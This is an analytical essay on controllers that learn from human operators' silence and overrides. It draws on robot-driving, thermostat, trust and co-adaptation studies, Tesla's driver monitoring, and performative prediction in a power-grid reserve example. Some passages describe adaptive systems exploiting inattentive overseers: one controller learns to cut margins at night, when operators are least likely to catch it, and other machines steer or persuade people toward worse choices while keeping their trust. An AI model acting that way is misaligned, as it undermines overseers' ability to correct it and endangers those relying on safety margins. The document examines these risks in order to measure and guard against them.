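Engineers have a good reason to train a controller on periods when the operator does not intervene, as well as on takeovers. If it learns only from takeovers, its data come mostly from emergencies, so it may learn to recover from a skid without learning to avoid one. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, tried to solve this problem for a small robot car. An expert watches the car drive, takes over when it drives badly, and then hands back control.

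Their method assumes that the expert considers some combinations of situation and action "good enough". While the car stays within that region, she leaves it alone, even if she would have driven differently. As soon as it leaves the region, she takes over. The algorithm uses the moment of the takeover to sort the record into three parts:

| Part of the record | Label | What the algorithm must learn |
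|---|---|---|
| Car's actions well before the takeover | Good enough | Q(s,a) ≤ B |
| Car's last actions before the takeover | Bad | Q(s,a) > B |
| Expert's actions after the takeover | To be imitated | Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for every other action a′ |

Q(s,a) scores action a in situation s, and lower scores are better. B, the cutoff between good enough and bad, is 0. Training penalizes each score by how far it falls on the wrong side of the cutoff, so an uncorrected action with a score of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3. The car drives by choosing the lowest-scoring of 64 short maneuvers. After each run, the algorithm adds the new record to the earlier ones and retrains. If the expert never takes over, the algorithm treats the whole run as good enough.

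Spencer and colleagues labeled the last 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 meters of driving, as bad. They based that number on how far ahead the car planned, because their expert reacted in much less time than the plan covered. With a slower expert, some of the actions that led to the trouble would be labeled good.

The method worked well with an alert expert. The car learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions after 311 samples of human control. A second method, which learned only from takeovers, needed 223 samples, but its steering was about 60 percent jerkier. A third, which imitated complete human demonstrations, had not learned the turn after 1,680 samples. Learning from the periods when the expert did not intervene had evidently helped the car drive smoothly.

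The car also kept a smaller distance from obstacles than the human did, averaging 0.40 meters compared with 0.68. Learning from the absence of intervention cannot be the only reason, because the cars trained by the two rival methods drove nearly as close or closer. But nothing in the algorithm favored the human's wider margin, since it treated passing closer to a wall as acceptable if nobody took over.

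In simulation, Spencer and colleagues replaced the expert with software whose tolerance for the car's mistakes they could adjust. When the software took over too readily, the car made too few mistakes to learn from and needed more of the expert's time. When the software was too tolerant, the car received almost no corrections and failed to learn.

The researchers also tested an inconsistent software expert in a racing game. It often gave very different scores to similar situations, so it labeled some bad actions as good and some good ones as bad. The car learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, as did the one that learned only from takeovers. The researchers thought a novice human might have a similar effect. An inattentive expert could be worse in one respect, because her errors mostly go in the same direction. She rarely takes over when the car is driving well, but she often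 fails to take over when it is driving badly, and that moves the learned cutoff toward danger.

After enough rounds, at least one version of the controller is mathematically guaranteed to fit the labels almost as well as the best one that could have been chosen in hindsight. This does not guarantee safety. If a tired expert lets the car pass 10 centimeters from a wall, the algorithm will learn that this is acceptable, and the guarantee will still hold.

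More recent work relies somewhat less on the absence of intervention. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, criticized the need to tune the point at which uncorrected actions stop counting as good. Their method pushes the value of a person's own actions toward +1 and the value of the actions that person overrides toward −1. Uncorrected actions get no fixed value. Their value depends on what happens next, so the robot does not copy an action just because nobody stopped it. However, overrides are the only source of negative values, so the method cannot learn that an action is bad if nobody ever overrides it or anything that follows.

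### How much is one silence worth?

Suppose the grid controller tries a narrower reserve, and the chance that it is acceptable is 0.5. An attentive operator would override a bad setting 90 percent of the time and a good one 5 percent of the time. She therefore stays silent 10 percent of the time if the setting is bad and 95 percent of the time if it is good. After one silence, the chance that the setting is acceptable is

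0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose her attention falls to a fifth, as it may once the automation has worked well for months. She overrides only 18 percent of bad settings and 1 percent of good ones:

| | Attentive operator | Attention at a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the setting is acceptable after one silence | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| After three independent silences | 0.999 | 0.64 |

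Each silence from the attentive operator multiplies the odds that the setting is good by 9.5, compared with only 1.2 for the inattentive operator. The inattentive operator would have to stay silent 36 times to provide as much evidence as the attentive one does in three. If the controller treats the inattentive operator as attentive, after three silences it will put the chance of a bad setting at about 1 in 860, when the real chance is more than 1 in 3.

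Several silences from the same shift are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because they are not independent. Suppose an operator is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, and stays that way for the whole shift. Three silences in that shift raise the chance that the setting is acceptable to 0.77, compared with 0.90 if her attention varied independently each time.

The example also assumes that the operator can recognize a bad setting. That is reasonable for a car drifting toward a wall, but a reserve that is too small may look adequate until a large power station fails. If she cannot tell good settings from bad ones, she will override both equally often, and the controller can't learn from her silence whether a setting is good, even if she never looks away.

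### Why operators stay silent

Agreement is one reason to leave a setting alone. An operator may also do so for reasons that have nothing to do with its safety:

| Reason for silence | Example | What the controller would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | She is on the phone when the reserve falls | Whether she looked at the display |
| Effort | Changing the schedule takes three calls and a written explanation | How much work an override involves |
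| Deference | She assumes the software, or the colleague who accepted the setting yesterday, knows better | Whether she made her own judgment |
| Late detection | She notices an hour later, after the controller has recorded the setting as acceptable | How long people usually take to object |

Home thermostat records provide good data on late detection. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Kane and Sharma (2019) analyzed records from 27,764 smart thermostats, concentrating on about 1,400 homes with a single occupant. They measured how long people who were at home took to change the temperature after the previous change. Half of the 2°F corrections came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8°F corrections came within about 15.

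A controller could easily mistake a slow objection for consent. In the cooling season, 28 percent of the 2-degree corrections came within 10 minutes and 60 percent within 40. A controller that recorded each new temperature as acceptable after 10 minutes without an override would have misjudged 72 percent of the temperatures that people later corrected by 2 degrees, and one that waited 40 minutes would have misjudged 40 percent. People took longest to object to small changes, so a controller that reduces a margin in small steps may receive objections too late to learn from them.

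These figures include only people who eventually overrode the setting, so they cannot show how many others were uncomfortable but put up with it. Kane and Sharma cite a utility's trial in which up to 30 percent of participants overrode or opted out of an 8-hour event, compared with 10 percent for a 3-hour one. Evidently, some people tolerate a setting for hours before they object, or object only when they expect it to last.

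The thermostat records also don't reliably show whether anyone was home to object. Motion sensors of this kind detect a person who is at home only about a third of the time, so the researchers had to estimate whether someone was home when the sensors detected no one. Overrides were ambiguous too, because more than half of them replaced a setting that the user had chosen earlier and so were not complaints about the automation.

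In a laboratory, researchers can check whether a robot was right when people did not intervene. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed colored shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm toward the correct hole. The researchers programmed a weak robot to fail in 48 of its attempts and a competent one to fail in 16. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

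According to the paper, people failed to correct 11 percent of the weak robot's failures and 3 percent of the competent robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust the competent robot too much. They suggested that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

However, the published figures contradict each other. If people missed 11 percent of the weak robot's 48 failures, they let about 5 failures and 16 successes pass, so about a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures. The paper reports this share as 4 percent. For the competent robot it reports 7 percent, when the other figures imply about 1 percent. Swapping the two robots' labels would remove most of the conflict and make the results fit the original prediction. Until someone checks the raw data, the study is poor evidence about which robot people supervise more carefully,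 and the paper's recommendation to be especially wary of silence when a robot is competent is equally doubtful. With either labeling, people who had a reason to pay attention missed between 3 and 11 percent of failures.

### Predicting when people will step in

Instead of assuming that people always object to bad actions, engineers can model when they object. In Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a person compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, and takes over if the improvement is worth the effort:

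chance of taking over = Φ(value of her action − value she expects from the robot − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The operator is more likely to step in when the robot is about to hit a glass jar than a plastic one, because stepping in would prevent more damage.

The effort of taking over, c, strongly affects how much the controller can infer when the operator does not intervene. Suppose her action would be 2 units better than the robot's if the robot's choice is bad, and no better if it is good. With c at 1, she takes over 84 percent of the time when the choice is bad and 16 percent when it is good, so a single failure to intervene raises the probability that the choice is good from 0.5 to 0.84. With c at 3, she takes over 16 percent of the time when the choice is bad and almost never when it is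 good, so the probability rises to only 0.54.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it fitted a block through a hole. The model predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did. In simulations, their method also learned faster than rival methods, but they used the same model to decide when the simulated humans would take over, which may have given their method an advantage.

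The model has no term for inattention. Raising c is not an adequate substitute, because an operator who finds overriding tiresome will still step in to prevent a disaster, while one who has left the room will not. The model also assumes that people know what the robot will do. An operator who wrongly believes that the controller always keeps a wide reserve sees nothing to correct, and the model would treat her inaction as agreement. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their model considers only the current situation, whereas people may watch for a while before they act.

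There is evidence that people watch for a while before intervening. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. Separately trained software estimated the quality of each robot action, and its estimates were nearly the same whether or not people stepped in at that step. People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over several steps.

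The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that was more likely to step in when progress stalled. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people did. Tests with a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions matched that order less well. The tests with real people had only four participants and two tasks, so the perfect match may be partly due to chance.

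If control-room operators behave the same way, a lack of intervention mostly means work is going smoothly. That would be a poor guide to safety margins, because a grid with a small reserve delivers power as smoothly as one with a large reserve. The evidence for this prediction is weak, since it comes from only eight people supervising simulated robot arms, but the prediction would be easy to test in a grid simulator.

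Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were often not very good. Their learning method therefore uses corrections as suggestions for what to try and scores the results by whether the robot completes its task, so it does not need to count a lack of correction as approval. This works for a task with a clear outcome, such as putting a pen in a bowl. A day without a blackout is a much weaker test of a power reserve, because most days pass without a blackout even when the reserve is too small.

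### When silence means no

Some people who train software use silence as a signal. It means an action was wrong if the trainer only praises correct actions, and right if she only corrects mistakes. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) showed that users give feedback in many ways. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that interpreting a lack of feedback correctly can make learning significantly faster.

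A controller could likewise learn what it usually means when a particular operator does not intervene. But those trainers were trying to teach, while an operator is trying to run a power grid and may not know that the controller learns from her, so she may have no teaching strategy for it to discover.

The meaning of a user's inaction also depends on what happens as a result. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Its developer trains the underlying model on whether users accept or reject these suggestions, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions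 as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mainly from leaving out suggestions they did not want.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar setup for an open-source coding assistant. The system records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes a different edit, so an absent programmer is counted as rejecting the suggestion. The controller instead counts an absent operator as accepting its schedule, because the schedule takes effect unless she stops it.

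Engineers could reverse this by requiring the operator to approve any reduction in the reserve. Her absence would then do no harm, but people also approve things out of habit. In Anthropic's coding study, only 13.6 percent of testers refused the dangerous command, and ordinary users refuse about 3 percent of requests. If those were one operator's refusal rates for bad and good settings, her approval would raise the chance that a setting is good from 0.5 to only 0.53. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of people, but it suggests that approval can be only slightly better evidence than silence that a setting is good.

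### Discounting silence when attention is low

A controller can give silence less weight when the operator is probably not watching. In the grid example, let w be her attention as a share of full attention. Each silence multiplies the odds that the setting is good by

(1 − 0.05w) / (1 − 0.9w)

When the operator is fully attentive, her silence is 9.5 times as likely under a good setting as under a bad one. The ratio falls to 1.8 at half attention, so silence has already lost most of its value as evidence, and to 1 when she is not watching at all. An override keeps its full value in this example, because a less attentive operator is still 18 times as likely to override a bad setting as a good one. The controller can therefore keep learning from her overrides while largely ignoring her silence.

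A controller that ignores the absence of intervention learns more slowly because it learns mostly from emergencies, the problem that Spencer and colleagues set out to solve. It will also keep some margins wider than necessary, which costs money.

Estimating w is harder than using it. An eye tracker can record that the operator looked at the reserve display, but not whether she thought about the number. Engineers could measure her override rate more directly by occasionally proposing a setting they know to be bad, in a simulator or with a safeguard that keeps it from taking effect. That would take many trials, because if she catches 4 out of 20 bad settings, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. She may also be more alert than usual if she suspects a test.

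An operator's attention changes during a shift. Suppose operators watch closely in the afternoon and poorly at four in the morning. A controller that assumes the same average attention all day will give too much weight to their silence at night. It will find that operators object least to narrow reserves then, and will learn to schedule them when operators are least likely to catch a mistake.

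## What happens when operator trust and the controller change together?

The operator and the controller can push each other closer to the safety boundary. An operator who sees the controller run safely with less reserve may trust it more and use up some of the margin herself. The controller may then learn from her behavior to cut the reserve further. But she may also grow wary and restrict the controller. The outcome depends on how strongly each responds to the other, and in which direction. In experiments, people and adaptive machines have changed each other's behavior within minutes, but the tasks involved no safety margin.

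### How trust rises and falls

In an influential experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days. They could control two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them to automation, and they rated their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply on the two trials when a pump responded inaccurately, according to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Lee and Moray modeled trust after each trial roughly like this:

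trust now = carried-over trust + effect of the plant's output − effect of any fault

Trust partly carries over from one trial to the next, so a drop fades gradually. If four-fifths of a drop carries over to each following trial, a 3-point drop still lowers trust by about 1 point five trials later.

Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. An operator can therefore come to rely on it more even if her trust in it stays the same, because she may lose confidence in her own skill as she gets out of practice.

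Yang and colleagues measured how much people's trust in an automated aid changes after each success and failure. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 tests. In each test, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's advice, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

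| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One piece of wrong advice lowered trust about as much as two to four pieces of correct advice raised it. This asymmetry does little to keep people from trusting automation too much when failures are rare. Even with the smallest gain and the largest loss in the table, trust would rise on average if the aid were right more than about 81 percent of the time, and most control-room automation is right far more often than that. In the experiment, average trust after the last test was 57 with the least reliable aid and 82 with the most reliable.

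These figures come from people who spent half an hour looking at pictures, and an operator who has lived through a blackout might lose much more than 5 points of trust. People forgave wrong advice more readily if they still ended up with the right answer, and that pattern may carry over better than the numbers. An operator might forgive a controller that cut the reserve too far on a quiet day, when no power station failed. She might not even count it as a mistake, in which case her trust would go up.

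Yang's group found in earlier work that the average person's trust levels off after repeated experience with the same automation. But a learning controller changes, so an operator who formed her opinion of it in January may be relying on a different control rule by June.

### Automation that estimates trust

Engineers have tried to build automation that detects when people trust it too much. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a decision aid that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts how much information it displays.

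Participants searched simulated buildings, half of which contained gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70 percent of the time. Searching took 7 seconds in heavy armor and 3 seconds in light armor, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armor lost another 20 seconds. The robot could display its advice alone, with a bar showing how much danger it had detected, or with both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

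When the robot reported no gunmen, trusting it was a mistake unless the extra information showed that it was right. There was still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so a search in light armor took an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 in heavy armor. Participants did not know how often the robot was wrong, and the researchers estimated that 87 percent of them began with high trust.

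Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to model how each display changed trust and workload. The aid inferred trust from whether people followed its advice, and workload from how long they took to decide. It tended to show more information when it estimated that trust was too high, particularly before a risky choice. In tests with another 197 people, always showing the images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between always showing the least and always showing the most in both decision quality and speed. They let designers choose a compromise, but they did not beat the fixed displays on both measures.

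The choice of goal strongly affected what the aid showed. When the researchers weighted quick responses and correct decisions equally, the aid never showed the images, even though they were the most helpful for catching its mistakes.

The aid's estimate of trust was also hard to distinguish from simple agreement with its advice. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the advice 98 percent of the time, and people with low trust rejected it more than 99 percent of the time. The aid followed a fixed rule during use, so it was adaptive only in the older sense. A learning controller could still use the same approach of showing people more evidence when they seem to trust it too much.

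### A model with two adapting parts

A small model with invented numbers shows what can happen when both sides respond. Let o be the percentage of the safety margin that the operator uses and c the percentage that the controller uses. Each would use 10 percent if the other used none:

o = 10 + a·c

c = 10 + b·o

The number a measures how the operator responds to the controller. If a is 0.5, she uses an extra half point of margin for every extra point the controller uses. If a is negative, she uses less as the controller uses more. The number b measures the controller's response to her in the same way.

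Either response could be positive or negative. The operator's response could be positive if the controller runs with less reserve and nothing goes wrong, since her trust would grow, but it could be negative if she can see the reserve shrinking. The controller's response is likely to be positive if it treats her silence as approval, but engineers could make it negative by having the controller widen the margin when she seems inattentive.

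Suppose that each side starts at 10 percent and adjusts once a month to what the other did the month before. The total share of the margin in use is then:

| a | b | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
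| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Never |

As long as the product ab is between −1 and 1, the total settles at

10 × (2 + a + b) / (1 − ab)

If only one side responds, with a strength of 0.5, the total rises from 20 to 25. If both respond at that strength, it rises to 40, 10 more than the two separate increases would produce, because each side also responds to the other's response. Researchers who studied the operator with a frozen controller, and then the controller with a scripted operator, would miss this extra use of the margin unless they also measured a and b.

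A wary operator can cut back by more than the controller adds. When a is −0.5 and b is 0.5, the controller uses 12 percent and the operator 4. Their total of 16 percent is below the 20 percent they would use if neither responded to the other.

When a and b are both positive and ab reaches 1, nothing inside the loop stops the total from growing. With both at 1, the whole margin is used up in the fourth month. The margin can also be used up when ab is well below 1. If a and b are both 0.8, ab is only 0.64 and the total settles, but at exactly 100 percent of the margin.

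Real operators are unlikely to respond as linearly as the model assumes. An operator's response might be positive for months and then turn sharply negative after a frightening failure, because failures change trust more than successes do. The model also leaves out other people, such as a supervisor who might notice the shrinking margin and step in.

### How speed affects the outcome

In the table, both sides adjust fully every month. If each moves only a fifth of the way each month, and a and b are both 0.5, the total takes 14 months instead of two to reach 35 percent, but it still ends up at 40 percent. Slower change gives people more time to notice it, though each month's step is also easier to miss.

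A difference in how fast the two adjust can matter more. Suppose the wary operator moves only a tenth of the way each month while the controller adjusts fully. The total rises to 24.5 percent in the first month and does not fall below 20 until the seventh. She eventually restrains the controller, but for half a year the pair uses more margin than if neither had responded.

In this model, speed affects only the path. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, found that with real people it can also change where the pair settles. In their first experiment, 20 people recruited online moved a cursor to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number m that the machine chose and the person could not see. The machine had a cost of its own to reduce,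 ½m² + h² − hm, and it kept adjusting m in steps:

new m = m − α(m − h)

Each participant tried seven learning rates (α) in random order, for 40 seconds each. When α was 0, m stayed at −0.2. When α was 1, the machine immediately copied the person's position.

When the machine did not adapt, people settled close to −0.2, their best response to a fixed m. When it adapted at the fastest rate, they settled close to +0.2, which cut their cost from 0.144 to 0.080 by the formula that set the bar's height. They had apparently discovered that moving the cursor also moved the machine, and used this to their advantage. Game theorists call the first result a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing alone, and the second a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side plans for the other's response.

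Chasnov and colleagues point out that speed would not have moved the settling point if people had kept making small corrections, as the machine did. The two-part model above assumes that people do this, so it may be wrong about operators who work out how the controller learns. Such an operator might override the controller early and often to teach it to keep a wider reserve, or might learn that it soon yields to overrides.

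A machine that adapts faster is not always better for its user. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) had 14 people follow a moving target with a cursor controlled by the muscles of one forearm. Software called a decoder turned signals from 64 electrodes into cursor movements. The decoder started each five-minute trial with random settings, and about every 20 seconds it calculated the settings that would have best fit the latest stretch of data. A slow version moved a quarter of the way to those settings, and a fast version moved three-quarters of the way.

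People's tracking improved significantly more with the slow decoder than with the fast one. Their way of controlling the cursor also changed less with the fast decoder, perhaps because it kept changing before they could learn it. This is one experiment with short trials, but the finding fits earlier theory. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review, notes that in mathematical models the pairing of a person and an adaptive algorithm can become unstable if their learning rates are poorly matched.

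Madduri also varied how heavily the decoder was penalized for large settings, which in effect limits how much of the work it does. This changed the users' estimated effort but had no significant effect on their tracking. A company that monitored only performance would have missed the change in effort.

A machine also may not need to keep learning while people use it. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) proved in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder with a user who has learned it perfectly. In practice, engineers may not know the best decoder in advance, and people's signals drift. Still, the result is a reason to test a well-chosen fixed controller before accepting the risks of one that learns.

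### Can the machine lead the person?

In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine learned to steer people. It responded to another 20 participants according to a rule, tried a slightly different rule in the next trial, and then moved toward whichever rule gave it the lower cost. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest it could achieve, and people were worse off than when they began. Calculated from the formula, their cost is 0.096 at the machine's ideal point, compared with 0.080 at the start.

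The participants responded sensibly, not carelessly, to the bar they saw, but the machine had changed how the bar behaved. A controller rewarded for low cost could likewise learn which schedules lead operators to accept a smaller reserve, even if no engineer intended this. Results from a ten-minute game may not apply to a power grid, though. The researchers deliberately gave the machine a goal that conflicted with people's interests, and the participants could not see what it was doing or override it.

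People may also follow a machine's lead when they could insist on their own choice. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to direct a robot arm toward one of two bottles. Each person said which bottle they wanted the robot to pick up first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as better.

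The robot behaved in one of three ways: it always went to its own goal, always went to the person's goal, or adapted to how willing the person seemed to switch. When adapting, it assumed that a person who noticed a disagreement would switch to the robot's goal with some probability, and it updated its estimate of that probability from the person's joystick input. It went to its own goal if the person seemed willing to switch, and to the person's goal otherwise.

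With this adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to its preferred bottle at least once in three attempts, compared with 2 of 17 when the robot always obeyed them. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them, and their trust in it did not differ significantly from their trust in the one that always obeyed.

In the experiment, the robot's bottle was better only because the researchers had given it a higher score, and the participants changed their minds without any sign that they had been wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues present this as an improvement in teamwork, and it would be if the robot knew better, for example because one bottle was too heavy to lift. If a controller wrongly concluded that 900 megawatts of reserve was enough, the same method could persuade its operators of this while keeping their trust. The robot also gave way to stubborn people, so those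 who most needed convincing that a choice was unsafe might never be convinced.

### What engineers would have to measure

To apply the two-part model to a real control room, engineers would need to know the sign, size and speed of each side's response. The controller's response is easier to measure. Engineers could retrain copies of the controller on records that differ only in how much margin the operators used, then compare the schedules the copies produce.

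The operator's response is harder because she and the controller are influencing each other all the time. If both use more margin in the same month, either one could have started it, or high demand could have affected both. Chasnov and colleagues dealt with this in their second experiment by shifting the machine's rule slightly between paired trials. They estimated each person's response as

change in the person's action / change in the machine's action

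In the control room, the ratio *a* is the extra margin the operator uses in response to the controller, divided by the extra margin the controller uses. If the controller uses 2 extra points of margin and the operator then uses 1 more than she otherwise would have, *a* is 0.5.

Without deliberate changes of this kind, the data can be misleading about whether users adapted. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) criticized the muscle-control research for this reason. The researchers estimated each user's control strategy from how the muscles responded to the target and cursor. But as the decoder changed, so did the situations the user faced, and those situations affect the estimate. Waggoner proved that a user whose strategy changes can produce exactly the same estimates as one whose strategy stays fixed.

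The users very probably did learn something, because they did better in the second half of the session than in the first, even though the decoder started afresh in every trial. The criticism applies to claims about how each person adapts, which an engineer would need to know to predict the next change. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder so that researchers can separate the user's response from everything else.

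Engineers can vary a safety margin at random without ever reducing it. They could schedule an extra 20 or 50 megawatts of reserve on randomly chosen days and record whether the operator approves more outages or fewer on those days. If she responds to extra reserve as strongly as she does to a shortage, but in the opposite direction, the test would reveal *a* without putting anyone at risk. The extra reserve would cost money, and the engineers would have to repeat the test over months, because a response that depends on trust may take that long to appear. A robot can respond much sooner. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot continually re-estimated what a person was trying to achieve, and for one representative participant its estimate settled in about 20 seconds.

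The measurements would also have to be precise, because a modest error in the measured responses produces a large error in the predicted result, especially when the responses are strong. If a and b are both measured at 0.5, the pair is predicted to settle at 40 percent of the margin. If both are really 0.3, it settles at 29 percent, and if both are really 0.7, it settles at 67 percent.

Predictions based on the average operator can be misleading too. Suppose each control room has its own controller with b at 0.9, and half of the operators do not respond at all while the other half respond with a at 0.9. An engineer who used the average operator would predict that the pair settles at 56 percent of the margin. But half of the rooms would settle at 29 percent, and the other half would run out of margin.

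### Tesla's driver monitoring

Tesla's driver-assistance system is the nearest case from everyday use, though it involves the company's decisions as well as the machine. Tesla loosened the system's driver monitoring in 2025 after users complained about it. Most American states ban texting while driving, but in December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the system allowed drivers to text, depending on the surrounding traffic.

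The drivers in the month-long Autopilot study had learned to work around the attention warnings but could not change the rule behind them. Once Tesla changed the rule in response to complaints, the drivers and the system were influencing each other.

People at Tesla decided to relax the car's monitoring and sent out new software, so this is not co-adaptation between a driver and a learning controller. In the two-part model, b describes the company's response to its customers. The company can take account of things a controller might never learn from, such as lawsuits, crash investigations and the law on texting. Commercial pressure can also influence it. Drivers who find the warnings irritating have a reason to complain, but drivers saved from a crash by a warning may not know it.

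Looser monitoring could conceivably make driving safer. If strict warnings lead people to switch off the assistance whenever they want to read a message, they may be texting while neither they nor the car is steering properly. The net effect depends on how many drivers had been switching off the assistance to text, and on how many who used to watch the road now text instead.

Making the permission depend on traffic creates a different problem. The driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but here the software also determines when it is safe for her to stop watching. If it fails to detect a stopped truck, it may both drive toward the truck and let her look at her phone, so the software's detection and the driver's supervision are likely to fail together.

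A company in Tesla's position could measure the drivers' response directly by sending the looser version to a randomly chosen half of its cars and comparing how long drivers look away, how late they brake and how often they crash. The trial would need to run for months to give drivers' habits time to settle. It should also count crashes that happen with the assistance switched off, to find out whether drivers have shifted their texting between assisted and unassisted driving.

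## Does repeated retraining settle down, and is the settled state safe?

Repeated retraining settles down if people respond weakly enough to each new version of the controller. The settled state can still be unsafe, because retraining usually fits the controller to operators' recent behavior, and operators may have become used to a safety margin that is too small.

Researchers call this problem performative prediction. It covers any model that changes the data on which engineers next train it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The two-part margin model describes a similar loop between operator and controller, but research on performative prediction gives a general condition under which such a loop settles.

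### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model fits a data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Engineers can check stability by comparing all models on the data that the current model produced, but to check optimality they would have to put each model into use and see how people respond to it.

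### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best value. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change.

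The condition comes from comparing two versions of a model that differ by a distance x. Their data differ by at most εx, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεx. With curvature γ, the best settings for the two sets of data can differ by at most βεx/γ. So each retraining multiplies the distance between the versions by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero wherever the model started.

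If it is above 1, the distance may grow. Retraining can still converge in a particular case, but Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence is no longer guaranteed. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model, retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded very strongly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is also not guaranteed if the curvature or smoothness condition fails.

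### A reserve that settles too low

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A controller sets a power grid's reserve, as a percentage of expected demand, and engineers retrain it every month. The new setting is the average reserve that operators left uncorrected in the previous month. Operators find a generous reserve wasteful and approve maintenance outages that cut into it, but they also get used to whatever they see. On average they accept

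4 + 0.6 × current reserve

The grid needs 15 percent to survive the loss of its largest power station.

| | Reserve | Distance from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5 above |
| After 1 retraining | 16% | 1 above |
| After 2 | 13.6% | 1.4 below |
| After 3 | 12.16% | 2.84 below |
| Eventually | 10% | 5 below |

If the loss is the squared difference between the setting and what operators accept, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.6, so each retraining moves the setting 40 percent of the remaining distance to 10. The setting converges, as the theorem implies, but the reserve is too small from the second retraining onward.

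The monthly changes shrink from 4 points to 2.4 and then 1.44. By the time they fall below 1 point, the reserve is about 11 percent. An engineer who watched only for convergence might still find these figures reassuring.

If operators' choices vary by the same amount at every reserve level, the 10 percent setting is performatively optimal as well as stable. No other setting would fit better, because 10 percent is where the setting equals the average reserve that operators accept. The problem is the loss, which measures how well the controller matches its operators and does not include the 15 percent reserve that the grid needs.

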